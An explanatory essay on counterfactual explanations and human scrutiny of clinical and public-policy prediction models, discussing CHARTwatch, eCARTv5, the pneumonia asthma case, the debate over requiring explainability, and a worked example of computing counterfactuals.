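# Counterfactual explanations and human scrutiny of model outputs in medicine and public policy

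## Models, decisions and kinds of explanation

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a computer model's input that would have changed its output. For example, the explanation for a hospital alarm might be that it would not have gone off if the patient had been breathing 20 times a minute. Such explanations come from explainable AI, the branch of computer science that tries to make models understandable to people. Hospitals, banks and public agencies use models to pick out patients, borrowers and benefit claimants, and the people who act on the outputs or are affected by them often cannot see what produced them.

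*From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of this sort, CHARTwatch, on the general internal medicine ward of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. A resident doctor receives a phone message that a named patient "is high risk for transfer to ICU [intensive care unit] or death". A link leads to the care protocol for such patients, but the message gives no reason for the rating. The doctor has to decide whether to believe the message, whether to go to the bedside now, and what to order on arriving.

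### From data to decision

A model is a program, usually fitted to past data, that turns facts about a case into an output such as a risk score, a label or a text. CHARTwatch is a model that uses a patient's age, sex, laboratory results and vital signs, which it draws from the hospital's databases every hour. Some of these records are wrong, such as a body temperature of 700 °C that the developers found. They trimmed extreme values and replaced missing measurements with the most recent ones, so a score can depend on a breathing rate that a nurse took many hours earlier. During testing, the hospital also switched to a new assay for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, and the team had to rescale the results before the model could use them. A nurse who re-measures a doubtful value is checking the model's inputs, before any question about its reasoning comes up.

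The program uses thresholds to sort its risk scores into high, medium and low. A threshold is the score, chosen by people, at which an output triggers an alert, a refusal or an investigation. The Toronto clinicians wanted few false alerts and recommended a ratio of two false alerts to each true one. The developers then looked for a threshold at which 40 per cent of the hospital stays with an alert would end in death or in a transfer to intensive care, the step-up unit or palliative care. In the first 19 months of use, the share was 27 per cent, or nearly three false alerts for each true one. Some of those alerts may count as false only because staff treated the patients in time, but the share had already fallen to 31 per cent in a silent test period, before the alerts went live.

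The effect of the threshold is easier to see in eCARTv5, an American model for the same task. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 97 inputs and an output scaled from 0 to 100. With the threshold at 93, the model flagged 51.8 per cent of the readings that came within 24 hours before a death or a transfer to intensive care, and 9.0 per cent of its flags were correct. With the threshold at 97, it flagged only 38.6 per cent of those readings, but 14.2 per cent of its flags were correct. A patient who scores 95 would therefore set off the alarm in a hospital that uses the lower threshold but not in one that uses the higher.

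A decision is what a person or institution does about the output. In Toronto, one output is used in several decisions. The doctor decides on an examination and treatment. Charge nurses use the risk groups to match experienced nurses with the sickest patients, and the palliative care team asks the doctor whether a consultation would help. The protocol for a high-risk patient requires staff to measure vital signs every four hours. Pou-Prom and colleagues found that staff followed it after 65 per cent of alerts in the first months and 74 per cent about a year later.

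The last consideration is the consequence for the patient. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that non-palliative deaths on the ward fell from 2.1 per cent before the system to 1.6 per cent with it. The evaluation compared the ward with its own past and with other units that had no alerts. It did not randomise patients, and any benefit came from the alerts, the training and the closer nursing combined. Similar tools have often failed to improve outcomes elsewhere, and even a good output cannot help a patient if nobody acts on it. *Prioritising deteriorating patients using time-to-event analysis* cites one success, the Advanced Alert Monitor, which combines its predictions with a dedicated surveillance team and structured follow-up.

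CHARTwatch is decision support, meaning that the model advises and a person decides; its developers suggested that clinicians use the predictions together with their own judgement. An automated decision takes effect without a person judging the case, as when a benefits agency's software stops a payment because a fraud score crossed a threshold. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The word "meaningful" matters because an official who approves every output within seconds is involved but hardly judges anything. The ICO (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently, so the label "decision support" is weak evidence of what a system's users do.

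A model is opaque if people cannot follow how it reached a particular output, even with access to its workings. A simple formula that a company keeps to itself is secret rather than opaque, and needs a different remedy. Early warning scores have become more opaque over time. Churpek and colleagues trace them from point scores that a nurse could add up by hand, through statistical formulas that fit in a spreadsheet, to models like eCARTv5, which combines a large number of decision trees. The more complex models were meant to predict deterioration more accurately. Given one reading that preceded a deterioration and one that did not, eCARTv5 ranked the dangerous one higher about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the hand-calculated Modified Early Warning Score.

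### The output, the decision and the patient

A doctor who asks "why?" about an alert may want to know why the model returned a high score, why the hospital responds to that score as it does, or why the patient is getting worse. These questions can have completely different answers, and a good deal of confusion about explanation comes from answering one when someone asked another.

An explanation of the output concerns only the program and the facts it received, while an explanation of the decision must also cover the threshold, the consequences of acting and of not acting, and the reasoning of the person in charge. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, use lending to separate the two. A bank can refuse credit without predicting that the applicant will default, and it may well lend to somebody with a high probability of default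 if the interest rate is high enough to cover the risk. They also show that a fact can strongly influence the prediction and have no effect on the decision. Suppose a hospital sets its alarm threshold at 93 and a patient scores 99, with three of those points coming from an abnormal blood result. The blood result helps explain the score but not the alarm, which would have gone off at 96 as well.

Explaining a patient's score need not explain the patient's illness. Rapid breathing may raise the score, but the patient is ill because of pneumonia or a clot in the lung, and a drug that only slowed the breathing would lower the score without treating the illness. Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that finding what caused a computer's output is comparatively easy, since anyone with access can change an input and watch what happens, but that this need not reveal anything about causes outside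 the computer. The difference is harder to see in lending. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) observes that the bank's model is the mechanism by which the bank decides, so a true statement about the model is also a true statement about one thing in the world, who gets a loan. Such a statement still does not explain why borrowers default.

Anyone who has to choose a remedy usually needs to understand the situation. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) describe a model that predicts which students will not finish high school on time. A student may be at risk because of one difficult course, bullying, poor transport, ill health or duties at home, and each calls for different help. Amarasinghe and colleagues think the inputs that drove a prediction can give useful hints about the cause, but concede that such explanations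 "are not truly causal". Someone who knows the school therefore has to check these hints.

### Attribution, rules and counterfactuals

Most explanations of opaque models are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method explains the output after the model is built. Three kinds are common. An attribution explanation lists how much each input contributed to the output, relative to a baseline case. A rule-based explanation gives a set of conditions that suffice for the output, whatever the other inputs are. A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output.

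Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, illustrated all three kinds of explanation for a model of patient deterioration. The attribution showed that the oxygen the patient was receiving about 26 hours after admission raised the predicted risk far more than the average input did. The rule was roughly that, with lactate above 1.4, delivered oxygen above 21 per cent (the level in ordinary air), a respiratory rate above 20 and a heart rate above 92, changes to the other inputs were unlikely to take the patient out of the top 5 per cent of risk. The counterfactual was that a lower heart rate, a lower respiratory rate, less delivered oxygen and a higher blood pressure would together have taken the patient out of that group.

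The counterfactual and the rule both refer to a threshold, so they bear on whether an alarm goes off, while the attribution concerns only the score. Fernández-Loría and colleagues criticize attributions for this reason. A rejected loan applicant who learns that income and loan amount weighed most still does not know whether changing one or both would have been enough. The counterfactual, however, does not show how much each of the four changes mattered.

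All three of these concern a single output, and the literature usually calls them "local" explanations, as opposed to "global" explanations, which describe the whole model. For eCARTv5, Churpek and colleagues report that the most important inputs overall were the highest respiratory rate in the past day, the delivered oxygen, the lowest blood pressure in the past day and the heart rate. A doctor can learn from this which inputs generally influence the model most, but not why it flagged a particular patient, who may be breathing normally. Conversely, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, warn that a local explanation covers only a small segment of the model's behaviour, so a reader who finds it sensible still can't tell whether the model is acceptable overall.

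The division between describing a whole model and explaining single cases is not entirely clean. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) notes that some descriptions of a whole model are aggregates of its behaviour over many single cases. It also notes that the definition of a local explanation does not require it to be consistent with other local explanations. Explanations for two patients can therefore each be accurate and still leave a doctor without a consistent picture of the model.

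### Two meanings of "policy"

In government, "policy" covers both deciding a person's case under an existing rule and choosing the rule. Deciding a case means settling whether a claimant gets a benefit or whether an inspector visits a particular house. Choosing the rule means settling who should qualify, how many houses to inspect, or where to set the threshold. On the Toronto ward, the doctor with the phone decides a case, while the clinicians who settled on two false alerts for each true one were choosing a rule.

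Amarasinghe and colleagues illustrate the difference with inspections for lead in homes. Suppose that 5 per cent of households have a lead hazard, and that 30 per cent of the homes a model selects have one. The city would find hazards six times as often as it would by inspecting at random, so following the model is probably a good rule. But an inspector who follows it would find no hazard in 70 per cent of the homes visited. An explanation that helps the inspector skip a mistaken visit would not help the city decide whether inspections are the best use of the money.

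Limited capacity links the two in a way that explanations of single cases tend to hide. One mental health programme that Amarasinghe and colleagues cite had enough staff to reach only 200 people at a time, so whoever ranked 201st got no visit. A counterfactual explanation could correctly identify a change in that person's record that would have moved them up a place. They would also have had a visit if the programme had employed one more social worker, but that is a change to the rule, and a method that searches only over the person's data cannot find it.

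### Who needs an explanation, and for what

Researchers have classified the audiences for explanations in several ways. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) divides them into users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. The four that matter most for scrutiny of outputs in medicine and public policy are the professional who acts on an output, the person it concerns, the auditor who checks the system and the policy maker who decides whether and how to use it.

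A professional must decide whether to act and what to do. An explanation is useful for the first decision if it helps to tell reliable outputs from unreliable ones, for instance by revealing that the model relied on something irrelevant. Without that help, people may fall back on their own view. Fernández-Loría and colleagues cite a field study in which AI systems slowed down doctors in a radiology department. The recommendations often conflicted with the doctors' judgement, and the doctors, who could not tell why, often kept to their own diagnoses. Different professions also want different information. Brown and colleagues cite earlier research in which physicians wanted insight into the patient's condition while nurses wanted information they could act on directly, which makes sense if physicians mostly diagnose and nurses mostly follow protocols.

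A person affected by a decision may want to contest it by arguing that it was wrong when the institution made it, perhaps because the data contained an error. They then need to know which facts the institution relied on, including facts they could never change. Or they may want recourse, meaning steps that would get them a different decision later. Those steps must be within their power; Amarasinghe and colleagues contrast reducing one's debt with reducing one's age by ten years. A patient on a ward rarely wants either from an alert, and mostly needs the doctor to judge the alert well.

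Auditors look for patterns across many cases. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe models that police departments use to predict which officers will be involved in misconduct or unjustified force. If developers train such a model on complete incident files, it can use the official finding on each incident, which would not be available when making a real prediction. The model then looks far more accurate than it is, and an explanation that ranks the "case state" field as important can reveal this error. Auditors and regulators also want formal, documented accounts, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that this may conflict with the simplicity end users want.

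The policy maker decides whether to adopt the model and on what terms, and so needs a description of the whole model in the vocabulary of the field. In the police example, a ranking officer can understand "a high number of investigations in the last 15 years" but not a "positive first principal component of arrest data". Even a clear description leaves out much of what the policy maker needs to know, such as how many officers the department can counsel, how many of the officers it flags will be the wrong ones, and whether counselling prevents misconduct.

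## Whether people need an explanation before they act

The case for requiring an explanation before anyone acts on a high-stakes output has four premises:

- Such outputs are sometimes wrong.
- A model's average accuracy does not show which ones are wrong.
- A person who must answer for the decision needs grounds to accept or reject the particular output in front of them.
- An explanation supplies those grounds.

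Scholars disagree about the conclusion, though each premise sounds reasonable. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on the question in medicine. They found no consensus, and no trend towards one over the six years the publications span.

Everyone in the dispute accepts that models make mistakes, though it can be hard to define what counts as one. Some of the alerts counted as false on the Toronto ward, for instance, may have been correct and led to timely treatment. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) argues more generally that accuracy is hard to determine when outputs lead to interventions. Some mistakes are also hard to foresee. Buijsman gives the example of Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for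 an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. But doctors and officials also make mistakes without models, so model errors justify requiring explanations only if explanations help people catch those errors.

Someone who knows only that 90 per cent of a model's outputs are correct cannot tell which ones are wrong. An explanation could help identify them, but Blackman and Veerapen point out that a clinician can also compare a patient with the people in the training data. A doctor who knows that a model learned mostly from patients over 60 has a reason to doubt its output for a 25-year-old, even without knowing how the model produced it.

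Average accuracy can also be high for a model that would be dangerous to use. The best-known case comes from research on pneumonia.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate of the several kinds of model they compared. These networks combine the inputs through many numerical weights that people cannot read as reasons. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the networks ranked the one who died as the higher risk 86 per cent of the time on one dataset. Logistic regression, a simpler formula that adds up weighted inputs, did so 77 per cent of the time. The researchers nevertheless judged the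 networks too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression.

The reason came from a less accurate model that learned readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other patients. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients directly to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Without hospital treatment, their risk is much higher than average. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have taken away the care that made their risk look low.

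Accuracy on past data could not expose this danger. Developers usually test a model on past patients whom they left out of its training. The asthmatic patients in the test group had also received intensive care, and most had also survived, so "low risk" was the right answer for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of asthmatic patients die when they go to intensive care and 30 per cent would die at home. A model that predicts 5 per cent will do very well in the test, while one that predicts 30 per cent will look badly wrong. In symbols, the model estimates

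P(death | asthma, usual care),

while the hospital needs to know

P(death | asthma, sent home),

and the records contain few asthmatic patients who were sent home. The test therefore favours the dangerous model. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, makes this point about asthma and several similar patterns, which a model gets credit for predicting.

The researchers could have repaired the asthma problem in the networks, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed repair. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, and a network had learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight. The rule-based model had found the pattern, so the researchers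 inferred that the more accurate networks must have found it as well. That inference is plausible, but nobody observed the pattern in the networks.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, and fitted a model that people can read and that was also accurate. Its risk score is a sum of separate terms:

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one input raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs, such as age and cancer. A doctor can see that the asthma term lowers the score and delete or redraw it. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because they too had received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports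 that the rule-based model of the 1990s had no rule about chest pain, so researchers learned of that problem only from the newer model. Reading one transparent model is therefore an unreliable way to find out what an opaque one has learned.

The case is often cited in favour of explanation. It is strong evidence that somebody with medical knowledge should inspect a model before a hospital uses it, but weaker evidence that every output needs an explanation. The researchers found the danger in a description of the whole model, before any patient depended on it. A doctor who received an attribution for one patient would have seen asthma in a list of 46 inputs and might not have questioned its sign.

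Defenders of opaque models also argue that the model was correct but the hospital was using it for the wrong purpose. They think the hospital only has to state what the model is for and validate it for that purpose. Caruana partly agrees. He calls it a good model for health insurers, who want to know how patients will fare under usual care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. However, validating it for choosing treatment would mean sending asthmatic patients home to see how many die. Caruana and colleagues note that changing or randomising care to collect better data is usually unethical. When that test can't be run, someone has to notice the problem by looking at the model.

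### Reliability without reasons

Doctors have often used treatments that worked before anyone could explain them. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism is still uncertain. Some convincing explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from coming back. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false.

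The philosopher Alex John London drew on this history in 2019 to argue that medicine should put accuracy before explanation. Blackman and Veerapen describe him as a figurehead of the sceptical camp. He reasons that a less accurate model harms patients by missing more disease or sending more healthy people for unnecessary tests, so anyone who insists on an explainable model must show that its benefits outweigh those harms. He also thinks that doctors' judgements are often as opaque as a model's, and that a model's accuracy is at least easy to measure.

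I think this argument defeats any blanket requirement in medicine, but there are limits to the comparison with drugs.

 

A drug works by the same mechanism in every hospital, but a model's performance can depend on local conditions. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for diabetic eye disease that surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) add that many models, unlike aspirin, change as they receive new data.

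London also limits his argument to cases where people lack causal knowledge. Much of medicine meets that condition, but a benefits office does not, because people wrote the eligibility rules and an official can usually state them. An agency that refuses a claim because of an opaque score therefore cannot defend itself by saying that nobody understands what makes a person eligible.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that people are justified in believing a model's results if the process behind them yields trustworthy results most of the time, a theory they call computational reliabilism. Their example is an imaginary system called dose-AI, which calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff may believe that a dose is right because dose-AI is reliable, even if nobody can follow the calculation. The evidence of reliability comes from outside the calculation.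 Developers compare results with known solutions and experimental data, check that the results are not artefacts of the model's design, review the model's past successes and failures, and consult experts.

This standard requires more than a high test score. Buijsman gives the example of a system that rates criminality from photographs of faces. It might do well in a technical test and still fail the standard, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality. Experts could have objected to the pneumonia models in the same way, but only once somebody knew how the models used asthma in their predictions.

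Durán and Jongsma argue that justified belief is "necessary but not sufficient" for action, though they are sometimes read as saying that a reliable output is enough. Suppose a model reliably detects that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately. Another waits for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected. Both believe the output and both put safety first, so an explanation of the output would not settle their disagreement. They have to justify their treatment decisions with reasons about risks and values that the model does not supply.

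Véliz and colleagues accept much of this but doubt that reliability lasts. They imagine a model that correctly learns to suspect serious cancer in patients from a postcode with a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model may then overdiagnose people who live there. Some of them have unnecessary surgery, and the records do not reveal the error because removing a tumour that would never have caused trouble looks like a success. An explanation that mentioned the postcode would at least give a local doctor the chance to object, but Véliz and colleagues put more faith in randomised trials to detect such overtreatment.

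The philosopher Maya Krishnan extends the sceptical case to discrimination. In Buijsman's account of her 2020 article, nobody needs to see inside a model to find out whether it treats groups unfairly, because an auditor can compare its outcomes across groups and use established techniques to correct a bias. This works well for groups that the auditor thinks to compare and has data on. It would not have found the asthma problem, because the model's predictions for asthmatic patients would have matched their actual deaths. A particular claimant also cannot learn from a fair overall pattern whether the agency made a mistake in their case.

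### When people act on the output

London, Durán and Jongsma, and Krishnan all judge a model largely by its results. Buijsman compares this with John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, under which a procedure such as a criminal trial is just if it reaches the right result often enough. He argues that a model's accuracy is not enough even by this standard, because the procedure includes the people who use the model.

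Some simple arithmetic shows why. Take a yes-or-no decision and let *a* be the share of the model's outputs that are correct, *r* the share of correct outputs that the person accepts, and *c* the share of wrong outputs that the person rejects. The share of correct decisions is then

*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *c*.

If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, and the person reviewing its outputs accepts 80 per cent of the correct ones and rejects 30 per cent of the wrong ones, the final decisions are right 75 per cent of the time. That is worse than the model alone and possibly worse than the person alone. Buijsman cites experiments in which people with an accurate model did no better than people without one.

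If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, correct outputs are nine times as common as wrong ones. An explanation that makes people reject one more of every hundred correct outputs must therefore make them catch at least nine more of every hundred wrong ones to break even. Explanations have to help people tell correct outputs from wrong ones, because an explanation that only makes people more suspicious can do harm, as can one that only makes them more trusting when the model is poor.

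Buijsman admits that common explanation methods, including counterfactuals, have shown little or no benefit in many experiments. He thinks the methods failed to make people understand the models, since the participants were also no better at predicting what a model would do next. He expects that real understanding would help, and cites a few studies in which it apparently did, using explanations designed for the task. His hope is reasonable, but the premise that explanations supply grounds is still the weakest of the four, and institutions cannot meet a requirement with explanations that have not been invented yet.

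Buijsman's other argument is about correcting mistakes afterwards. A claimant who suspects an error in the data needs to see the data, not an explanation of the model's reasoning. But a claimant who accepts the facts and objects to the agency's conclusion needs to know how the agency reached it. One proposal he discusses would let people suggest an alternative rule and test it against the model's. He replies that with an opaque model, nobody knows exactly where the existing rule's boundaries are, so it is unclear what the alternative would correct.

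Developers also need to know why an error occurred to prevent the next one. Buijsman is less confident on this point and concedes that the hope of targeted repairs may be "wishful thinking". Even when developers know what caused an error in a neural network, they can often do little except retrain the network on different data.

### What the affected person is owed

Some arguments for explanation do not depend on better results at all. Buijsman collects four of them:

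- Kate Vredenburgh (2022) appeals to informed self-advocacy. People need to know how a system of rules works so that they can pursue their goals within it, and so that they can hold somebody to account when it treats them unfairly.
- Bram Vaassen (2022) appeals to autonomy, in the sense of being able to shape one's life according to one's own goals.
- Seth Lazar (2024) is concerned with the legitimacy of power. Institutions that use AI gain power over people, and in a democracy they owe those people an explanation of how they use it, even if they use it for the common good.
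- Berman Chan (2023) argues that respect for patients' dignity and autonomy requires doctors to be able to explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment.

These arguments are strongest where an institution has power over someone and applies rules that the person could respond to. A claimant who does not know why an agency stopped a benefit cannot supply the missing document or argue that the agency misread the case. On the Toronto ward, however, the alert is not used against the patient, and an unexplained alert that brings a doctor to the bedside does not obviously give the patient less control over their life.

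An institution could try to meet the demand with information about the system as a whole, such as its purpose, its error rates and how people can appeal. Buijsman, who has proposed such a scheme, thinks such information would let people protest against the use of a system. It would not help somebody who accepts the system but believes it went wrong in their own case.

In medicine, Durán and Jongsma object more directly to the argument from autonomy. They consider a model that ranks treatments by how much they extend life, for a patient who would rather suffer less. They argue that the problem is the patient's lack of choice, not the model's opacity. If the doctor presents several treatments with their risks and side effects, the patient can choose among them without knowing how the model ranked them. Blackman and Veerapen compare an unexplained output to an idiopathic diagnosis, one with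 no known cause. They also object that many arguments for explanation treat a doctor who consults a model as if the model were making the decision.

This objection works only if the doctor knows which values to discuss. Véliz and colleagues describe a model that recommends a course of chemotherapy and may have built-in assumptions about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life. If neither the doctor nor the patient can find out what those assumptions are, they may mistake a value judgement for a medical fact. A ranked list of treatments would not solve this, since the same assumptions could determine the ranking. The patient needs to know what the model was built to maximise, though not a full account of how it works.

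### Explaining the decision instead of the model

Buijsman concludes that people must be able to explain the decision, and that they can sometimes do so even if nobody can explain the model they used. For this to work, the model's output should not be almost the same as the decision. If a model outputs "sepsis" and the doctor only has to agree or disagree, any explanation of the diagnosis has to refer to the model. Buijsman gives three examples of a better division of labour between people and models.

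A system for suspected sepsis suggests hypotheses and further tests that would reduce the uncertainty, instead of giving a verdict. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from test results that doctors already know how to interpret. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and a model examined the images independently, and a woman had further tests if either of them flagged her. At a health insurer, a model approved straightforward claims automatically and passed the rest to employees, who assessed them without seeing any advice from the model. Every rejection was therefore decided by an employee who could give reasons for it.

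The proposal is attractive because it does not depend on any explanation method working. It fits CHARTwatch fairly well, since the alert sends a doctor to the bedside, and what the doctor finds there can justify the treatment. But an opaque output still has consequences in all these arrangements. A woman flagged only by the model has to undergo further tests, and nobody can tell her why it flagged her. Claimants whom the insurer's model does not approve wait longer for their money, and if it tends not to approve people from a certain group, careful review by employees at the next stage will not undo the delay. On a busy ward, patients without an alert may get less attention without anyone having made a decision about them that could be explained.

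The separation is also impractical in some settings. If a programme has room for 200 people and uses a model to rank candidates, the ranking nearly determines who gets a place. Officials would hardly need the model if they could assess every candidate independently. The institution then has to choose between an interpretable model, a post-hoc explanation of an opaque one, and reliance on tests of the model's performance.

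### Models that need no separate explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Her main objection to post-hoc explanations is that they cannot be completely faithful to the model. If a simpler model reproduced the opaque one exactly, the institution could use the simpler one instead. If it reproduces only 90 per cent of the outputs, it explains the others wrongly. Users do not know which those are, so they have the same trouble judging the explanations that they had judging the original model.

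Durán and Jongsma argue that when one program explains another, the user needs a reason to trust the explaining program, which may be just as opaque. But they draw the opposite conclusion from Rudin's. They think transparency only moves the problem elsewhere, so they would rather establish that the original model is reliable. They also suspect that limiting medicine to interpretable models would defeat the purpose of using AI.

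Whether it would depends on how much accuracy an interpretable model sacrifices. Rudin calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off. The results of Caruana and colleagues support her for their two tasks, predicting death from pneumonia and predicting a return to hospital within 30 days. The figures are again the share of patient pairs that a model ranks correctly, a measure called the AUC:

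| Model | Readable? | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Sum of curves for single inputs | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Sum of curves, with pairs of inputs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forests (many decision trees) | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (many small models in sequence) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The best readable model came first on pneumonia and effectively tied for first on readmission. The table contains no neural network, but neural networks in the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, which would put them level with the best readable model. Buijsman cites four other studies, including one on public policy, that found no clear inverse relation between accuracy and explainability. The comparison between eCARTv5 and the hand-calculated warning score does not establish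 such a relation, because a more accurate readable model than that score could have been built.

This evidence is limited because both of Caruana's tasks use inputs that already mean something to a doctor, such as age or blood pressure. A single pixel in a chest X-ray means nothing by itself, so a curve for each pixel would explain nothing. A trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility is not inevitable, but there may well be one for images.

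Readability is also a matter of degree. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) questions the common assumption that simple formulas are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. A formula with thousands of terms is hard for anyone to work through, and the readmission model had more than 4,000. Caruana and colleagues reply that far fewer matter for any one patient, often less than a hundred, and show that sorting the terms picks out the important ones. For one patient with a 93 per cent predicted risk of returning, the list began with 40 previous hospital visits and frequent recent admissions. This is easy to understand, but it shows only part of the model, and a reader of the top six terms has to trust that the rest do not contain another asthma rule.

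Readable models can lead people to mistake a visible association for a cause. Caruana and colleagues warn against this, and London thinks it counts against the whole project of making models readable. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, by contrast, rejects the charge that preferring interpretability is a "lethal prejudice", arguing that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one. That preference could be mistaken, but a hospital gains nothing from a model's extra accuracy if its doctors ignore the model. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote proposes treating opacity as a problem to the extent that it stops a model from working in new settings or stops clinicians and machines from deciding well together. By that test, an institution should prefer a readable model where it is about as accurate, and otherwise ask what problems the opacity causes in practice.

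### Validation instead of explanation

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues objected to post-hoc explanation on different grounds in 2021. They argued that current methods cannot reliably justify a decision about a single patient, and that hospitals should rely on thorough validation across different populations. Their example is the heat map, which colours the parts of a medical image that most influenced the output. A heat map may show that one region of the lung strongly influenced the output, but not which feature of that region mattered. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume that the model used the same feature a doctor would have used.

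Validation is essential, and the model that failed in Thailand needed a trial under local conditions far more than it needed an explanation. But validation measures average performance, so the doctor still does not know which outputs are wrong. It can also miss errors that the data hide, as it did with asthma, and it goes out of date, as with the closed factory. An explanation too unreliable to justify a treatment may still give a developer reason to suspect the model and test it properly.

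The objections also do not apply equally to every kind of explanation. A heat map is too vague to be false, and a simplified copy of a model can misrepresent the original. A counterfactual explanation is a specific claim about the model, and anyone with access to the model can check it by rerunning the model on the changed input. The check does not show that the output was justified. A doctor who learns that the alarm would not have sounded at 20 breaths a minute still has to decide whether this patient's rate of 24 is worth worrying about.

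## What a counterfactual explanation is and how it is computed

Counterfactual explanations are easy to check but harder to find. Many changes to a patient's record would have cancelled an alarm, so somebody has to decide which ones make good explanations and how a computer should search for them.

### The 2017 definition

Most later work starts from the definition in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). Under this definition, an explanation states that the model returned score p because certain inputs had certain values, and that it would have returned score p′ if those inputs had had other values and all others had stayed the same. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. Ideally the new values differ from the old ones as little as possible. The idea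 comes from philosophers such as David Lewis, who analysed "what if" statements by asking what is true in the closest possible world.

A counterfactual explanation is only about the model. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a man who believes a woman is trustworthy because she is a Capricorn. He would not believe this if she had another star sign. This counterfactual correctly explains his belief, although star signs have nothing to do with trustworthiness.

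Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people affected by automated decisions understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a different result in future. A single counterfactual rarely does all three equally well. An applicant who is told about the £45,000 can contest the refusal if the bank has recorded her income wrongly, and otherwise knows what to aim for, but she learns little about how the bank weighs income against debts. If the bank changes its model before she applies again, that income may no longer be enough.

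### An invented alert

Consider a very simple alert model for a hospital ward:

score = 0.5 × lactate + 0.1 × respiratory rate + 0.02 × age.

Lactate is a blood value that tends to rise in severe illness. The model triggers an alert at a score of 5 or more. A patient with a lactate of 3.0, a respiratory rate of 26 and an age of 70 scores 1.5 + 2.6 + 1.4 = 5.5, so the alert goes off. A formula this short can be explained without special methods, but it is simple enough to check every step by hand.

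Each of these changes would have brought the score down to 4.9:

| Change | Size of change | MAD | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate from 26 to 20 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Age from 70 to 40 | 30 | 12 | 2.5 |
| Lactate from 3.0 to 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 3 |

Slightly smaller changes to age or lactate would also have worked (44 years or a lactate of 1.9), but equal scores make the three easier to compare.

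The doctor can also use the counterfactual about breathing to see how large a measurement error would cause a false alert. If a nurse counts breaths for half a minute and doubles the result, miscounting by three makes the rate wrong by six, which would be enough. This is a medical example of using a counterfactual to contest a model's output.

### Measuring the smallest change

Changes of six breaths a minute, 30 years and 1.2 units of lactate are in different units, so Wachter and colleagues put them on one scale by dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how much the input usually varies between people. The MAD is the median distance between each person's value and the median value. If five patients breathe 14, 16, 18, 21 and 40 times a minute, the median is 18, the distances from it are 4, 2, 0, 3 and 22, and the MAD is 3. It would still be 3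 if someone had typed 400 instead of 40, which is useful because hospital records can contain errors such as a body temperature of 700 °C.

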